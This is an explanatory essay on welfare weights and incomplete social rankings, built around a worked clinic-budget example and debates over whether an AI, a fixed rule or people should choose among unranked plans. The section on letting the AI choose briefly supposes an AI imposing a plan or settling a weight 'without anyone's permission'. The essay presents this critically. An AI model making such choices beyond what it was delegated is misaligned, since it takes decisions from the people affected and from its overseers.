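# Who should choose when a range of welfare weights leaves several options open: the AI, a fixed rule or people

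## What a range of welfare weights can and cannot decide

A welfare weight is the number by which a planner multiplies one person's or group's gain before adding the gains together. Any organization that compares policies that benefit different people uses such weights, even if it doesn't write them down. Economists and philosophers have argued about them for most of a century in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's interests into one decision.

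Software now makes some of these comparisons. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the systems that allocate road space, water and power grid capacity are increasingly automated, and they complain that engineers mostly rely on industry convention to decide what society wants from these systems. An AI that recommends one social policy over another also needs weights. Evidence and argument may rule out some weights but still leave a range, and different weights within that range can favor different policies. The choice then falls to the AI, to a rule its designers fixed beforehand, or to people.

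### Why a sum needs comparisons between people

Knowing who prefers what is not enough to weigh one person's gain against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. If the state moves a little of Peter's money to Paul, Paul approves and Peter objects. If Peter were the poor one and Paul the rich one, Paul would still approve of the transfer and Peter would still object. A planner who uses only these preferences has to judge the two transfers alike, although the first helps the poor and the second helps the rich.

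The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, without comparisons of welfare between people, no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Sen (1999) explained in his Nobel lecture that this impossibility remains even if the planner knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another. It can be avoided only if the planner can compare one person's welfare with another's.

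To add up people's gains and losses, a planner needs to know the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a unit comparison. The planner doesn't need to know who is better off overall.

### The clinic budget

Suppose an AI advises a health authority on how to divide a clinic budget between two districts, north and south. There are five plans, and for each one the AI has estimated the welfare gain in each district on that district's own scale.

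| Plan | North's gain | South's gain |
|---|---|---|
| North plan | 10 | 2 |
| Even plan | 6 | 6 |
| South plan | 2 | 9 |
| Mixed plan | 7.5 | 4 |
| Old plan | 4 | 5 |

The North and Even plans tie at 12 when the two columns are added as they stand. Doubling every northern figure, as an analyst might by reporting in half-units, puts the North plan first with 22, ahead of Mixed at 19 and Even at 18. Halving the northern figures instead puts the South plan first with 10. People's health under each plan is the same in all three sums. Only the rate of exchange between the districts changes, and a welfare weight sets that rate.

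The north's weight is *w* and the south's is 1 − *w*. The weights can be set to add to 1 because only their ratio affects the ranking. If the evidence and arguments leave *w* between 0.4 and 0.7, a unit of northern gain counts for at least two-thirds as much as a southern unit and at most two and a third times as much. Each value of *w* in that range gives an admissible weighting, which is a set of weights that neither evidence nor argument has ruled out.

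Thin data can produce a range of welfare weights, but a range can also remain when people's preferences are measured well. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, treat people's utilities (numerical measures of how well off each person is) as comparable when they can all be expressed in one common unit. In the simplest case, an extra unit of some good adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever else they have. But some groups' preferences fit more than one common unit, and totals in different units generally rank the options differently. Choosing a unit then requires further economic or moral premises. The paper shows that three well-known methods of adding up welfare under risk differ only in the unit they use.

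### Ranking the plans without settling the weight

Most work before 1970 treated welfare as either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) worked out a continuum of assumptions between these extremes. His standard example is that most people can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against a shopkeeper's ruin.

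Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, restates the model compactly. The planner adds up weighted welfare but knows only that the true weights lie in some set. Any blend of two weightings in the set is also in the set. The ranking rule is then:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ under **every** admissible weighting.

Here x₁ is the first person's or group's welfare under option *x*, and so on. If *x* is better under some admissible weightings and *y* is better under others, the rule does not rank the pair. The ranking is therefore incomplete, but it is consistent in that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.

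For the clinic, each plan's score is *w* times the north's gain plus (1 − *w*) times the south's.

| Plan | Score | At *w* = 0.4 | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 + 8*w* | 5.2 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| South | 9 − 7*w* | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Mixed | 4 + 3.5*w* | 5.4 | 5.75 | 6.45 |
| Old | 5 − *w* | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Every plan's score is a straight line in *w*, so a plan that beats another at both ends of the range beats it everywhere in between. Old loses to Even at both 0.4 and 0.7, so Old is dominated, meaning that a single other option beats it under every admissible weighting. The other four are undominated because the ranking of each pair reverses somewhere inside the range.

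Even would beat Old without any weights, because both districts gain more from it. Economists call this test the Pareto criterion, and it ranks only that pair out of the ten pairs of plans. Limiting *w* to the range from 0.4 to 0.7 ranks two more pairs, because North and Mixed each beat Old at every weight in that range, although both give the south less than Old does. If *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, neither plan would beat Old at every weight.

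Two plans have to be compared at the same *w*. Their score ranges can overlap even when one plan always scores higher, which is easy to miss when reading such a table. A sixth plan with gains of (9, 1) would score between 4.2 and 6.6, while North scores between 5.2 and 7.6. These ranges overlap, but the sixth plan is exactly one point behind North at every weight.

"Unranked" also does not mean "equally good". North and South are unranked, and so are South and Old (they cross at *w* = 2/3), but North beats Old under every admissible weighting. If unranked options were equally good, North and Old would be equally good too. An AI that treated unranked options as interchangeable could switch from North to South and then from South to Old. Neither switch would be to a worse option, but the AI would end with a plan that is worse than North under every admissible weighting.

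### Optimal and maximal options

An incomplete ranking makes it necessary to separate two ideas that everyday talk of "the best option" runs together. In Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, an optimal option is one that is at least as good as every other option, and a maximal option is one than which no other is better. With a complete ranking the two coincide. With an incomplete one there can be several maximal options and no optimal one, which is the clinic authority's position: North, Even, South and Mixed are all maximal, and none of them is at least as good as the other three. (Maximal and undominated can come apart when two options tie at an end of the range, but here none do.)

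Moving from the South plan to the Even plan gives the north 4 more units and the south 3 fewer. This is worthwhile when 4*w* exceeds 3(1 − *w*), which is when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Moving from Even to North gives the north another 4 units and the south 4 fewer, so it is worthwhile only when *w* is above 1/2. South is therefore best when *w* is between 0.4 and 3/7, Even when it is between 3/7 and 1/2, and North when it is above 1/2.

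Mixed is not the best plan at any weight. It comes closest at *w* = 1/2, where it trails the best plan by a quarter of a point. But no single plan dominates it, because it beats North when *w* is below 4/9, South when *w* is above 10/21, and Even when *w* is above 4/7. Being best at some weight is therefore a stronger property than being undominated.

The case for discarding Mixed on that ground depends on adding up the gains without adjusting for inequality. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, study planners who disagree about how much to mind inequality, and represent the disagreement as a set of functions that each count a further gain for less the more a person already has. The logarithm is one such function. If we treat the clinic gains as welfare levels measured from zero and add their weighted logarithms instead of the gains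 themselves, Mixed comes first from about *w* = 0.65 to the top of the range. So a planner who is unsure about inequality as well as about the weights has some reason to keep Mixed.

Sen argues in his lecture that fairly limited comparability will quite often be enough for a social decision. Pivato lists policies that crude comparisons can settle, such as moving wealth from the fabulously rich to the abjectly poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. In these cases, one side has far more at stake than the other. The clinic decision is harder because the stakes are similar, but the authority still would not need an exact weight. If new evidence ruled out every *w* below 1/2, North would become optimal even though the weight could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The result depends heavily on the endpoints of the range, so whoever sets them has influence over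 it.

A designer might prefer a rule that needs no exchange rate. Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash rule for a grid operator that has to cut back solar producers' output but cannot verify how much each producer suffers from a lost unit. The rule multiplies together each party's improvement over a fixed worst case and picks the option with the largest product. Rescaling one party's figures changes every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With zero gain as the worst case, the clinic products are 36 for Even, 30 for Mixed, 20 for North, 20 for Old and 18 for South, so the rule picks Even.

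This rule ignores what the authority knows about the weights. It scores North and Old equally at 20, although North is better at every weight anyone has been able to defend. The rule also needs a justification for its worst case and for counting the two districts equally. Hall and colleagues note that the factors in the product can carry unequal exponents, for instance to reflect how many people each party represents. If the north has more residents, people will argue about the exponents as they did about the weights.

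### Three ways to choose from what remains

With Old gone, the authority has four remaining options and a budget to pass. It can respond in one of three ways:

- The AI chooses one of the four, by its own judgment or at random.
- A tie-breaker chooses, meaning a rule fixed in advance that selects one of the remaining options without further judgment. "Take the plan with the most equal gains" would select Even.
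- People choose. The AI makes a referral: it hands the four plans to officials, residents or some other body and leaves the decision to them.

Eliminating Old does not favor any of these responses. Old is worse than Even at every admissible weight, so any kind of chooser can reject it. Narrowing the four plans to one requires a further premise, which differs with the response.

If the AI recommends North because North has the highest score, it is acting as if *w* were at least 1/2, which the evidence did not show. Recommending South commits it to a weight of 3/7 or less. The AI could reply that it simply took one of several maximal options, without expressing a view about the weight. That reply has some force. Sen's article gives "decisional inescapability" as one reason why the act of choosing matters, since a choice may have to be made even if the judging is unfinished. Here the budget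 year starts on a fixed date, and taking a maximal option is a sensible way to act on an unfinished ranking. But the same argument would equally justify letting the mayor toss a coin among the four options, so it doesn't show that the AI should choose.

Someone also has to justify a tie-breaker by explaining why equal gains, or any other feature, should decide between plans that the range of weights leaves open. A good reason may have belonged in the original comparison. If the only reason is convenience, the southern district can fairly ask why it should give up the 3 extra units it would get under the South plan compared with Even.

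Referring the choice to people assumes that they have the standing to settle it for both districts and that their decision is worth the time it takes. The table cannot support either assumption, though referral can look modest because the AI stops where its evidence stops. A council elected mainly by northern voters may know no more about *w* than the AI does, and it has a stake in the answer.

Sen's other reason for attending to the act of choice applies to all three responses. People can care about how a choice is made, including who makes it, which Sen calls "process significance". Southern residents might accept the North plan from a council they helped elect but resent the same plan, with the same 2 units of gain, from a machine. Others might trust the machine more than the council. The scores don't reflect these differences, because the AI estimated the gains from each plan before anyone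 had asked who would choose it.

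## Finding out why the options are unranked

The best response for the clinic depends on why the weight is still unsettled. A range from 0.4 to 0.7 could come from a small survey or from a moral dispute that no survey could end, and it would look the same in a table. This section distinguishes four causes because they need different remedies.

| Cause | How it might arise for the clinic | What would resolve it |
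|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about welfare | Nobody knows how much healthy life a unit on the north's scale represents | Measurement |
| Unfinished moral reasoning | Analysts have not worked out whether the scale already gives extra credit to sicker patients | More analysis |
| Reasonable disagreement | Residents have firm views on how much priority the sicker district deserves, and the views differ | A fair procedure |
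| Values that fix no further ranking | A well-informed resident has thought it through and still finds neither plan better | A decision or a commitment |

### Splitting the range into its parts

One range can have several of these causes at once. Suppose the clinic's weight combines a factual estimate with a moral one. A thin survey suggests that a unit on the north's scale represents between 2/3 and 4/3 as much healthy life as a unit on the south's. The north is also the sicker district, and while some people would count a given health gain there the same as one in the south, others would count it up to 7/4 times as much. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a ratio of northern to southern weight between 2/3 and 7/3, which corresponds to *w* between 0.4 and 0.7. The South plan is best when this ratio is below 3/4, Even when it is between 3/4 and 1, and North when it is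 above 1.

If a better survey put the factual part above 1, the ratio would be above 1 on every moral view in the range. North would then be best, and the authority wouldn't need to settle the moral question. If the survey put the factual part at 0.7, the ratio would run from 0.7 to about 1.2, and South, Even and North would each still be best on some moral view. The remaining range would come from the moral question, so a larger survey couldn't eliminate it.

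Moral argument could also settle the matter without new facts. If it showed that northern health gains deserve more than one and a half times the weight of southern ones, North would be best even at the survey's lowest estimate.

An AI can run this test before it refers the decision to anyone. It holds one part of the weight fixed, varies the other, and checks whether the best plan changes. The AI must record where each end of the range came from, because the two endpoints alone aren't enough to run the test.

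### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls a ranking tentatively incomplete if more information or thought may close its gaps, and assertively incomplete if the gaps remain when the reasoning is done.

Sen's example of a lasting gap in a ranking is Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen insists that this conclusion is an answer, since Ashraf has judged the pair. Ashraf can also still rank many other pairs. For instance, he can prefer losing Nineveh to losing all of Syria.

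In Sen's distinction, missing facts do not always make a gap tentative, and moral difficulty does not always make it assertive. Some gaps in information cannot be closed in practice, especially when the consequences lie in the future. The clinic authority, for example, may never learn how patients would have fared under a plan it did not adopt. A moral gap can be tentative because the problem is complicated and people do not see everything that follows from what they already know, just as they do not instantly see the answer to a mathematical puzzle. An AI may help with such gaps by working through implications that nobody has had time to trace.

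A tentative gap can still be open when the decision is due. Sen says that advice to find more information or reflect more is an evasion if the choice has to be made now. He applies this to the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. One stack was very likely bigger or tastier, but the ass could not tell which, and it would have done better to eat from either. For the clinic, a tentative gap is a reason to keep the decision easy to revise, perhaps by fixing the budget for one year while the survey continues. An assertive gap gives no such reason, because no pending result would close it.

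Disagreement between people is a separate matter, since each person's own ranking may be complete. Sen thinks public reasoning can reduce these differences but doesn't expect it to remove them. People can agree that economic equity and personal liberty both matter and still weigh them differently. Before treating a disagreement as one about values, someone should ask the parties for their reasons. Residents who disagree about giving the north priority may have different beliefs about how much illness the north has.

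### Parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about whether values ever leave two options truly unranked. A sceptic can say that whenever neither option seems better, either they are equally good or one is better and we don't know which.

The small-improvement argument is an objection to the claim that the options are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and asks the reader to fill in the details so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career slightly better. If the two careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would be better than the philosophical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two were not equally good.

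The clinic plans show the same pattern. North and South are unranked, and raising the south's gain under the South plan from 9 to 9.5 improves that plan at every weight, but it still does worse than North when *w* is above about 0.48. The same would happen if the whole range came from a survey with little data and the true weight were 0.6, so we can't tell from the pattern which of the four causes is responsible.

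Chang answers the charge of ignorance with cases in which ignorance is implausible. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person is missing. Chang then imagines an appointments committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. The members study the writings, collect opinions, argue at length and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. She says that they have positive evidence for this conclusion and haven't just failed to find a winner.

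The coffee case is more convincing, but the clinic case is more like the committee's. An official has no special authority over how much a stranger gains from treatment, so the claim that values no longer settle the choice is only as reliable as the factual and moral work that came before it.

Chang believes that some unranked options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. To show that they are comparable, she imagines making Michelangelo a worse sculptor in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until he is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one tiny step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the real Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "comparable with" is vague, so the argument resembles the puzzle in which removing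 one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If the expression is precise, he says, Chang's argument is either circular or will persuade nobody who doubted its conclusion.

John Broome offers the main rival account in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He thinks unranked options are borderline cases of "better than", much as some purples are borderline cases of being redder than a certain orange. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague statement is definitely true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. The clinic's ranking rule has the same form, with each admissible weighting as one way of making "better" precise. For Chang, "North is better than South" would be false if the plans were on a par, whereas for Broome it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false. *Instances of Indeterminacy*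 (Piggins and Salles, 2007) discusses Broome's account alongside Sen's partial comparability.

Broome once rested his case on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is definitely false that *x* is better than *y*, but not definitely false that *y* is better than *x*, then *y* is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France would then be definitely better, and so definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

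Broome now gives more importance to what happens over a series of choices. When the AI switches from North to South and then from South to Old, at least one of the switches is for the worse at every admissible weight. If the options are unranked because of vagueness, the AI has therefore definitely made a mistake, even if nobody can say at which step. If they are unranked for some other reason, each switch is permissible on its own, and Broome finds no satisfying explanation of the mistake.

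In her own chapter of the collection, Chang accepts that result. She argues that rational people may change direction in life and end up with something worse than they could have had. She also objects that vagueness is too easy to resolve. We can settle whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald by stipulating an answer, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question as open as before.

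Chang's defence of changing direction is more persuasive for a person's own career than for a public budget, where residents bear the consequences of a change of mind they had no part in. On either theory, an authority has good reason to record its choice and check later choices against it.

### Whether the theory changes who should choose

Southern residents have the same grounds for wanting a say whether the options are unranked because of vagueness or because of parity. Moving from South to North gives the north 8 more units and the south 7 fewer, whatever the right theory of "better" is. Even if vagueness only calls for drawing a line, which a machine could do, drawing it between North and South has these large consequences. Parity may leave room for the personal commitments that Chang thinks people can make in hard cases, but a commitment that settles someone's own career does not automatically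 bind another district.

The choice of decision-maker depends more on whether the plans are unranked because of ignorance. If one plan is better and someone could find out which, whoever has the best evidence and methods should do so, and that may include the AI. Once both sides accept that no further fact or argument will rank the plans, skill at estimating welfare no longer gives anyone a special claim to choose.

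Disagreement and parity are harder to tell apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If he is right, options on a par will tend to produce reasonable disagreement. The authority can still ask whether individual residents have firm views. If they do and those views conflict, some residents will lose on something they care about, so the fairness of the procedure matters a great deal. If most residents cannot rank the plans, they may be content for an accountable body to pick one.

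### The Mixed plan as a test case

The theories do differ over the Mixed plan (7.5 for the north and 4 for the south), which is undominated but never best.

The same distinction arises in decision theory when the chooser has a set of probabilities instead of a set of weights. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022), an option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set, just as an option can be best under at least one weighting. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that E-admissibility is stricter than being undominated, but that the two are equivalent if the chooser may also randomize.

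A 50–50 lottery between North and Even beats Mixed at every admissible weight, although neither North nor Even does so on its own. The lottery gives the north an expected gain of 8 and the south an expected gain of 4. Its expected score is 4 + 4*w*, which is *w*/2 higher than Mixed's score of 4 + 3.5*w*.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) examine negative dominance, a principle that rules this out. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They show that, on plausible background assumptions, anyone who believes that some options are incomparable must give up either negative dominance or another attractive principle. Under that other principle, a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

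They present this as an argument against incomparability itself. They think those who want to keep incomparability would most naturally give up negative dominance, particularly if an incomplete ranking is an indeterminate choice among complete ones. Broome holds something close to this view of incomplete rankings, under which the lottery can defeat Mixed. Someone who believes in parity has more room to keep negative dominance, and so to keep Mixed. In separate work, Lederman has built a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance. It has to reject the standard independence axiom, under which combining two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged.

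The clinic lottery also needs a stronger assumption than the one Tarsney and his co-authors use, namely that a gamble is worth its average outcome. The north trades a certain 7.5 for an even chance of 10 or 6, and the south trades a certain 4 for an even chance of 2 or 6. The north gains and the south loses nothing only if gambles are valued this way. Neither region gets an unambiguously better prospect, and a southern resident who dreads ending up with 2 can reasonably prefer Mixed.

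A simpler reason to drop Mixed, which doesn't depend on anyone drawing lots, is that some other plan has a higher total whatever weight the residents settle on. The reason to show it to them anyway is that they may care about more than the total. In the logarithm example, for instance, a concern about inequality can put Mixed first. The AI has no authority to decide for the residents that inequality and risk don't count.

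The AI should therefore leave Mixed off the shortlist but show it alongside, with the reason it was removed, so that anyone who rejects the reason can ask to restore it. The clinic's remaining options are North, Even and South.

### A short diagnosis

Before making a referral, the AI or its operators can work through these steps:

1. Find the weights at which the best plan changes. For the clinic they are 3/7 and 1/2. Evidence that only moves the range between 0.55 and 0.7 can't affect the choice.
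2. Ask what is responsible for the part of the range on each side of those weights. If it is a missing fact that someone can obtain in time, measure it.
3. If the facts are in and the range still crosses one of those weights, look for unfinished reasoning, such as double counting or an implication that nobody has checked.
4. Ask informed people for their own weights and their reasons. If they hold firm views that still differ after discussion, use a fair procedure.
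5. If the same people cannot rank the plans, and small improvements do not change that, treat the matter as one for decision.

The steps can go wrong in two important ways. One is to ask people to vote on a question of fact. Suppose residents vote for the South plan before the survey is finished, and the survey then puts the factual part of the ratio at 1.2. This means North was the better plan on every moral view in the range, including the views of those who voted for South. They were guessing about health, and would have done better to wait a few more weeks for the survey.

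The opposite error is to have an AI research a question that facts can't settle. If the factual part is already known to be close to 0.7, another survey may narrow the estimate without ruling out any of the three plans. The AI may report a single weight anyway, and readers will mistake a moral choice for a factual finding. If the Old plan stays in force during the research, both districts are left with the one plan that is disfavored under every admissible weight.

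## Letting the AI choose

Suppose the clinic authority has finished its diagnosis. The survey results are in and nobody has found an error in the reasoning, but North, Even and South are each still best at some weight between 0.4 and 0.7. The AI that drew up this shortlist could choose one of the three plans itself and enter it in the budget.

### The case for it

The main argument for letting the AI choose is that it can't choose wrongly. None of the three plans is worse than another under every admissible weighting, so nobody can show that the AI's choice was a mistake. A southern resident who objects to the North plan has to appeal to a weight below 1/2, and the authority can answer that higher weights are just as defensible. If all three plans are acceptable, convening people to choose one seems wasteful.

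People also often select things without a deciding reason. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their paper *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing, in which differences in our preferences determine which option we take. A person who is strictly indifferent has no such differences, and so picks. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans, and observes that commercial societies would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose in such cases. She also suggests that picking may be at the core of what we are. If it is acceptable for people to pick, it may be acceptable for an AI to pick for them.

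The AI can also choose quickly. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car may face many choices with no best answer on a single trip, and that handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create serious hazards. If an elected council has told the AI to decide, the decision also seems to carry the council's authority.

Officials may even find it a relief to let the AI choose. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that autonomous machines can leave nobody responsible for an outcome, and that this is sometimes welcome. A councillor who would otherwise have to tell southern patients that their district lost might welcome it.

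### A permissible option can have the wrong chooser

Suppose a cancer patient can have one of two treatments, one offering a somewhat longer life and the other milder side effects, and there is no medical basis for ranking them. If a surgeon goes ahead with one without asking, the patient has a serious complaint even though the treatment wasn't a bad one, because the decision belonged to the patient. Similarly, the permissibility argument establishes only that no plan on the clinic's list is a mistake, not that the AI has the standing to impose one on two districts.

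Ruth Chang makes a related point in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). The interviewer suggested that an AI that forces a ranking would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of their choices is bad, but a child who follows all of them becomes the person the parents wanted. The example is about living one's own life, so it applies only partly to a public budget. But it shows that people can lose something when others decide for them, even if every decision is acceptable.

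Delegation can give the AI the standing it lacks, but only if the terms cover this choice. A council that asked the AI for advice on dividing the budget hasn't asked it to divide the budget. An instruction to "find the best plan" doesn't cover this case either, since the AI has found three candidates and no best one. Councillors who delegated because they expected the data to settle the matter haven't agreed to an arbitrary pick. They would have to know that the analysis could leave several options open and say that the AI may choose among them. They also can't delegate authority they don't have, so a council with no right to settle the matter for the south can't give the AI that right.

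### Why the plans are not like soup cans

The shopper is strictly indifferent between the cans, so a small discount on one would settle the choice. A small improvement to the South plan doesn't settle the choice between the clinic plans, so the AI isn't indifferent between them in this sense. The shopper can pick arbitrarily because it doesn't matter which can goes into the basket. The choice of plan does matter, since moving from South to North gives the north 8 more units and the south 7 fewer.

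Ullmann-Margalit's remark about the core of our being implies that big decisions may also be picks. Someone may drift into a career without a deciding reason, and we don't usually think they have wronged anybody. But they live with the result themselves, whereas the AI would be picking for other people, who would have to live with what it picked.

Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. When operators tell a language model to "take any of the three", its selection is closer to a hunch, because it doesn't draw lots and any tendency from its training to favor one sort of answer will influence the result.

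Sources disagree somewhat about how much the stakes matter. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* holds that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. Wang gives the stakes more weight, and thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but seems unfitting for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother.

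High stakes alone don't rule out letting an AI choose. Removing the Old plan affects the health of two districts, but nobody needs to object to the AI doing it, because Even is better for both. When the options are unranked, however, the selection is arbitrary, and the stakes determine how much somebody loses from it. The AI may therefore remove Old on its own but should not choose between North and South.

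### Chang's objection to tossing a coin

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines that make decisions to proliferate, and she wants to make them safe rather than ban them. She proposes building machines that recognize when options are on a par. When they are, according to a passage that Wang quotes, a machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

Chang contrasts parity with three other situations in which the relation between the options always allows tossing a coin. Under uncertainty, the options are like two black boxes, and the chooser may open either. Incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice, so nothing forbids a random selection. If the difficulty comes from a vague concept, the chooser may make it more precise arbitrarily. Chang thinks options on a par are different because people can do something better than toss a coin. Her example in the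 Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* is a person who commits to Harry and thereby makes him the best partner for them, though he had been on a par with Tom and Dick. People can also drift into a relationship with Harry without committing. Chang holds that machines can never make such commitments.

This would make the AI's permission to choose depend on whether Chang or Broome is right. The AI could toss a coin between North and South if "better" is merely vague, but would have to stop if the plans are on a par. Yet southern residents have the same grounds for wanting a say in either case.

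Chang's rule also leaves room for some coin tosses. She says that tossing a coin between options on a par is never *intrinsically* permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. But she sets aside extrinsic reasons, such as saving time, so a budget deadline could still justify a coin toss on her view. The stronger objection to letting the AI choose concerns standing, and it doesn't need a theory of parity.

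Wang asks why AI should have to recognize hard choices when ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognizing them and few complained. Wang answers that this limitation matters more in AI because designers often make AI more general than the older software and supervise it less closely.

### Whether a machine can recognize a hard choice

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity sets a limit on AI that no technical progress will remove. Machine learning needs an objective function, which gives each result a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but when two options are on a par, neither is better and they aren't equal. So no objective function can represent a hard choice. On this view, learning the function from people's behavior won't help, because people create some of their reasons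 when they commit to an option, and before that they have no complete set of preferences to learn.

The argument succeeds against a system that reduces everything to one score, but the clinic AI scores each plan at every weight in the range and reports the pairs whose order changes. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) add that parity poses a challenge for robots because, unlike "better than" and "equally good", it is not transitive. But the clinic's ranking rule already produces a non-transitive relation, as the switches from North to South to Old showed, and a few lines of code can represent it.

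Wang describes a more general design with the same structure. An AI contains several reward models, each with its own precise and permissible set of weights for trading the objectives against each other. If every model ranks the same option first, the AI prefers that option. If the models rank different options first, and small improvements don't change that, the AI reports a hard choice. Wang presents this as a concept and doesn't test whether it is feasible.

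The clinic example shows one way this could go wrong. Suppose a designer uses only two models, with the north's weight at 0.4 and 0.7. The first ranks the South plan highest and the second ranks North highest, so the AI correctly flags a hard choice. But neither ranks Even highest, because Even is best only when the north's weight is between 3/7 and 1/2. If the AI presents only the plan each model ranks highest, people will have to choose between the two most lopsided plans without seeing the compromise. Adding a third model at 0.45 would fix this, but such omissions will be harder to notice in a problem with many groups and weights.

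An AI that recognizes a hard choice can't resolve it as Sartre's student might, by thinking it over and coming to care more about one side. Wang says it would have to change its own objectives, and existing methods allow this only within frameworks that people design. Wang sees a possible benefit in giving AI this ability. If we ever want to hold an AI accountable for a hard choice, the choice has to come from its own deliberation, and a random choice doesn't. But most philosophers doubt that AI can be accountable in this sense, and the ability would have a serious drawback. An AI that reasoned its way from "anything between 0.4 and 0.7" to 0.6 would have decided, without anyone's permission, how much the health of southern residents counts.

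### Choices that the designers have already made

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Goodman cites an overview that lists more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness. Some require equal error rates for both sexes, others an equal chance of a recommendation, and others that the algorithm ignore sex. Goodman also cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural conditions generally conflict. The first requires a given score to mean the same thing for both sexes. The second requires men and women who turn out to be suitable to have the same average score, and the third requires the same for those who turn out to be unsuitable. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one, and calls delegating that commitment "not only impossible" but "unconscionable".

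The proof shows that designers must give something up, but not that the definitions of fairness are on a par. Wang illustrates the general point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option beats the other on every dimension, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Likewise, one definition of fairness may be clearly better for a particular use. Goodman's example still shows that somebody has to settle on a definition before the algorithm can run, so "letting the AI choose" can mean letting its designers choose without saying so.

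Wang finds this in self-driving cars, where the planning software adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and no one claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear risk. Wang contrasts this with a study by Bertsimas and colleagues on sharing donor livers across the United States. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and identified those that no other policy beat on every measure, such as total deaths and differences in access between regions. They left the choice among these to the policy community.

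Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, want developers to act more like the liver researchers. They apply Chang's idea of a hard choice to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. In their view, developers should settle beforehand only the questions that would stop the system from working if left open, and leave the rest to the people affected. Developers should also provide channels for dissent and keep open the option of not building the system.

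By this rule, the clinic's designers should leave *w* as a range, since the AI can score the plans without settling on one value. Dobbe and colleagues also ask whether people can leave a system (exit) or change it by speaking up (voice). A southern patient can't easily leave the local health authority, so they have to rely mostly on voice.

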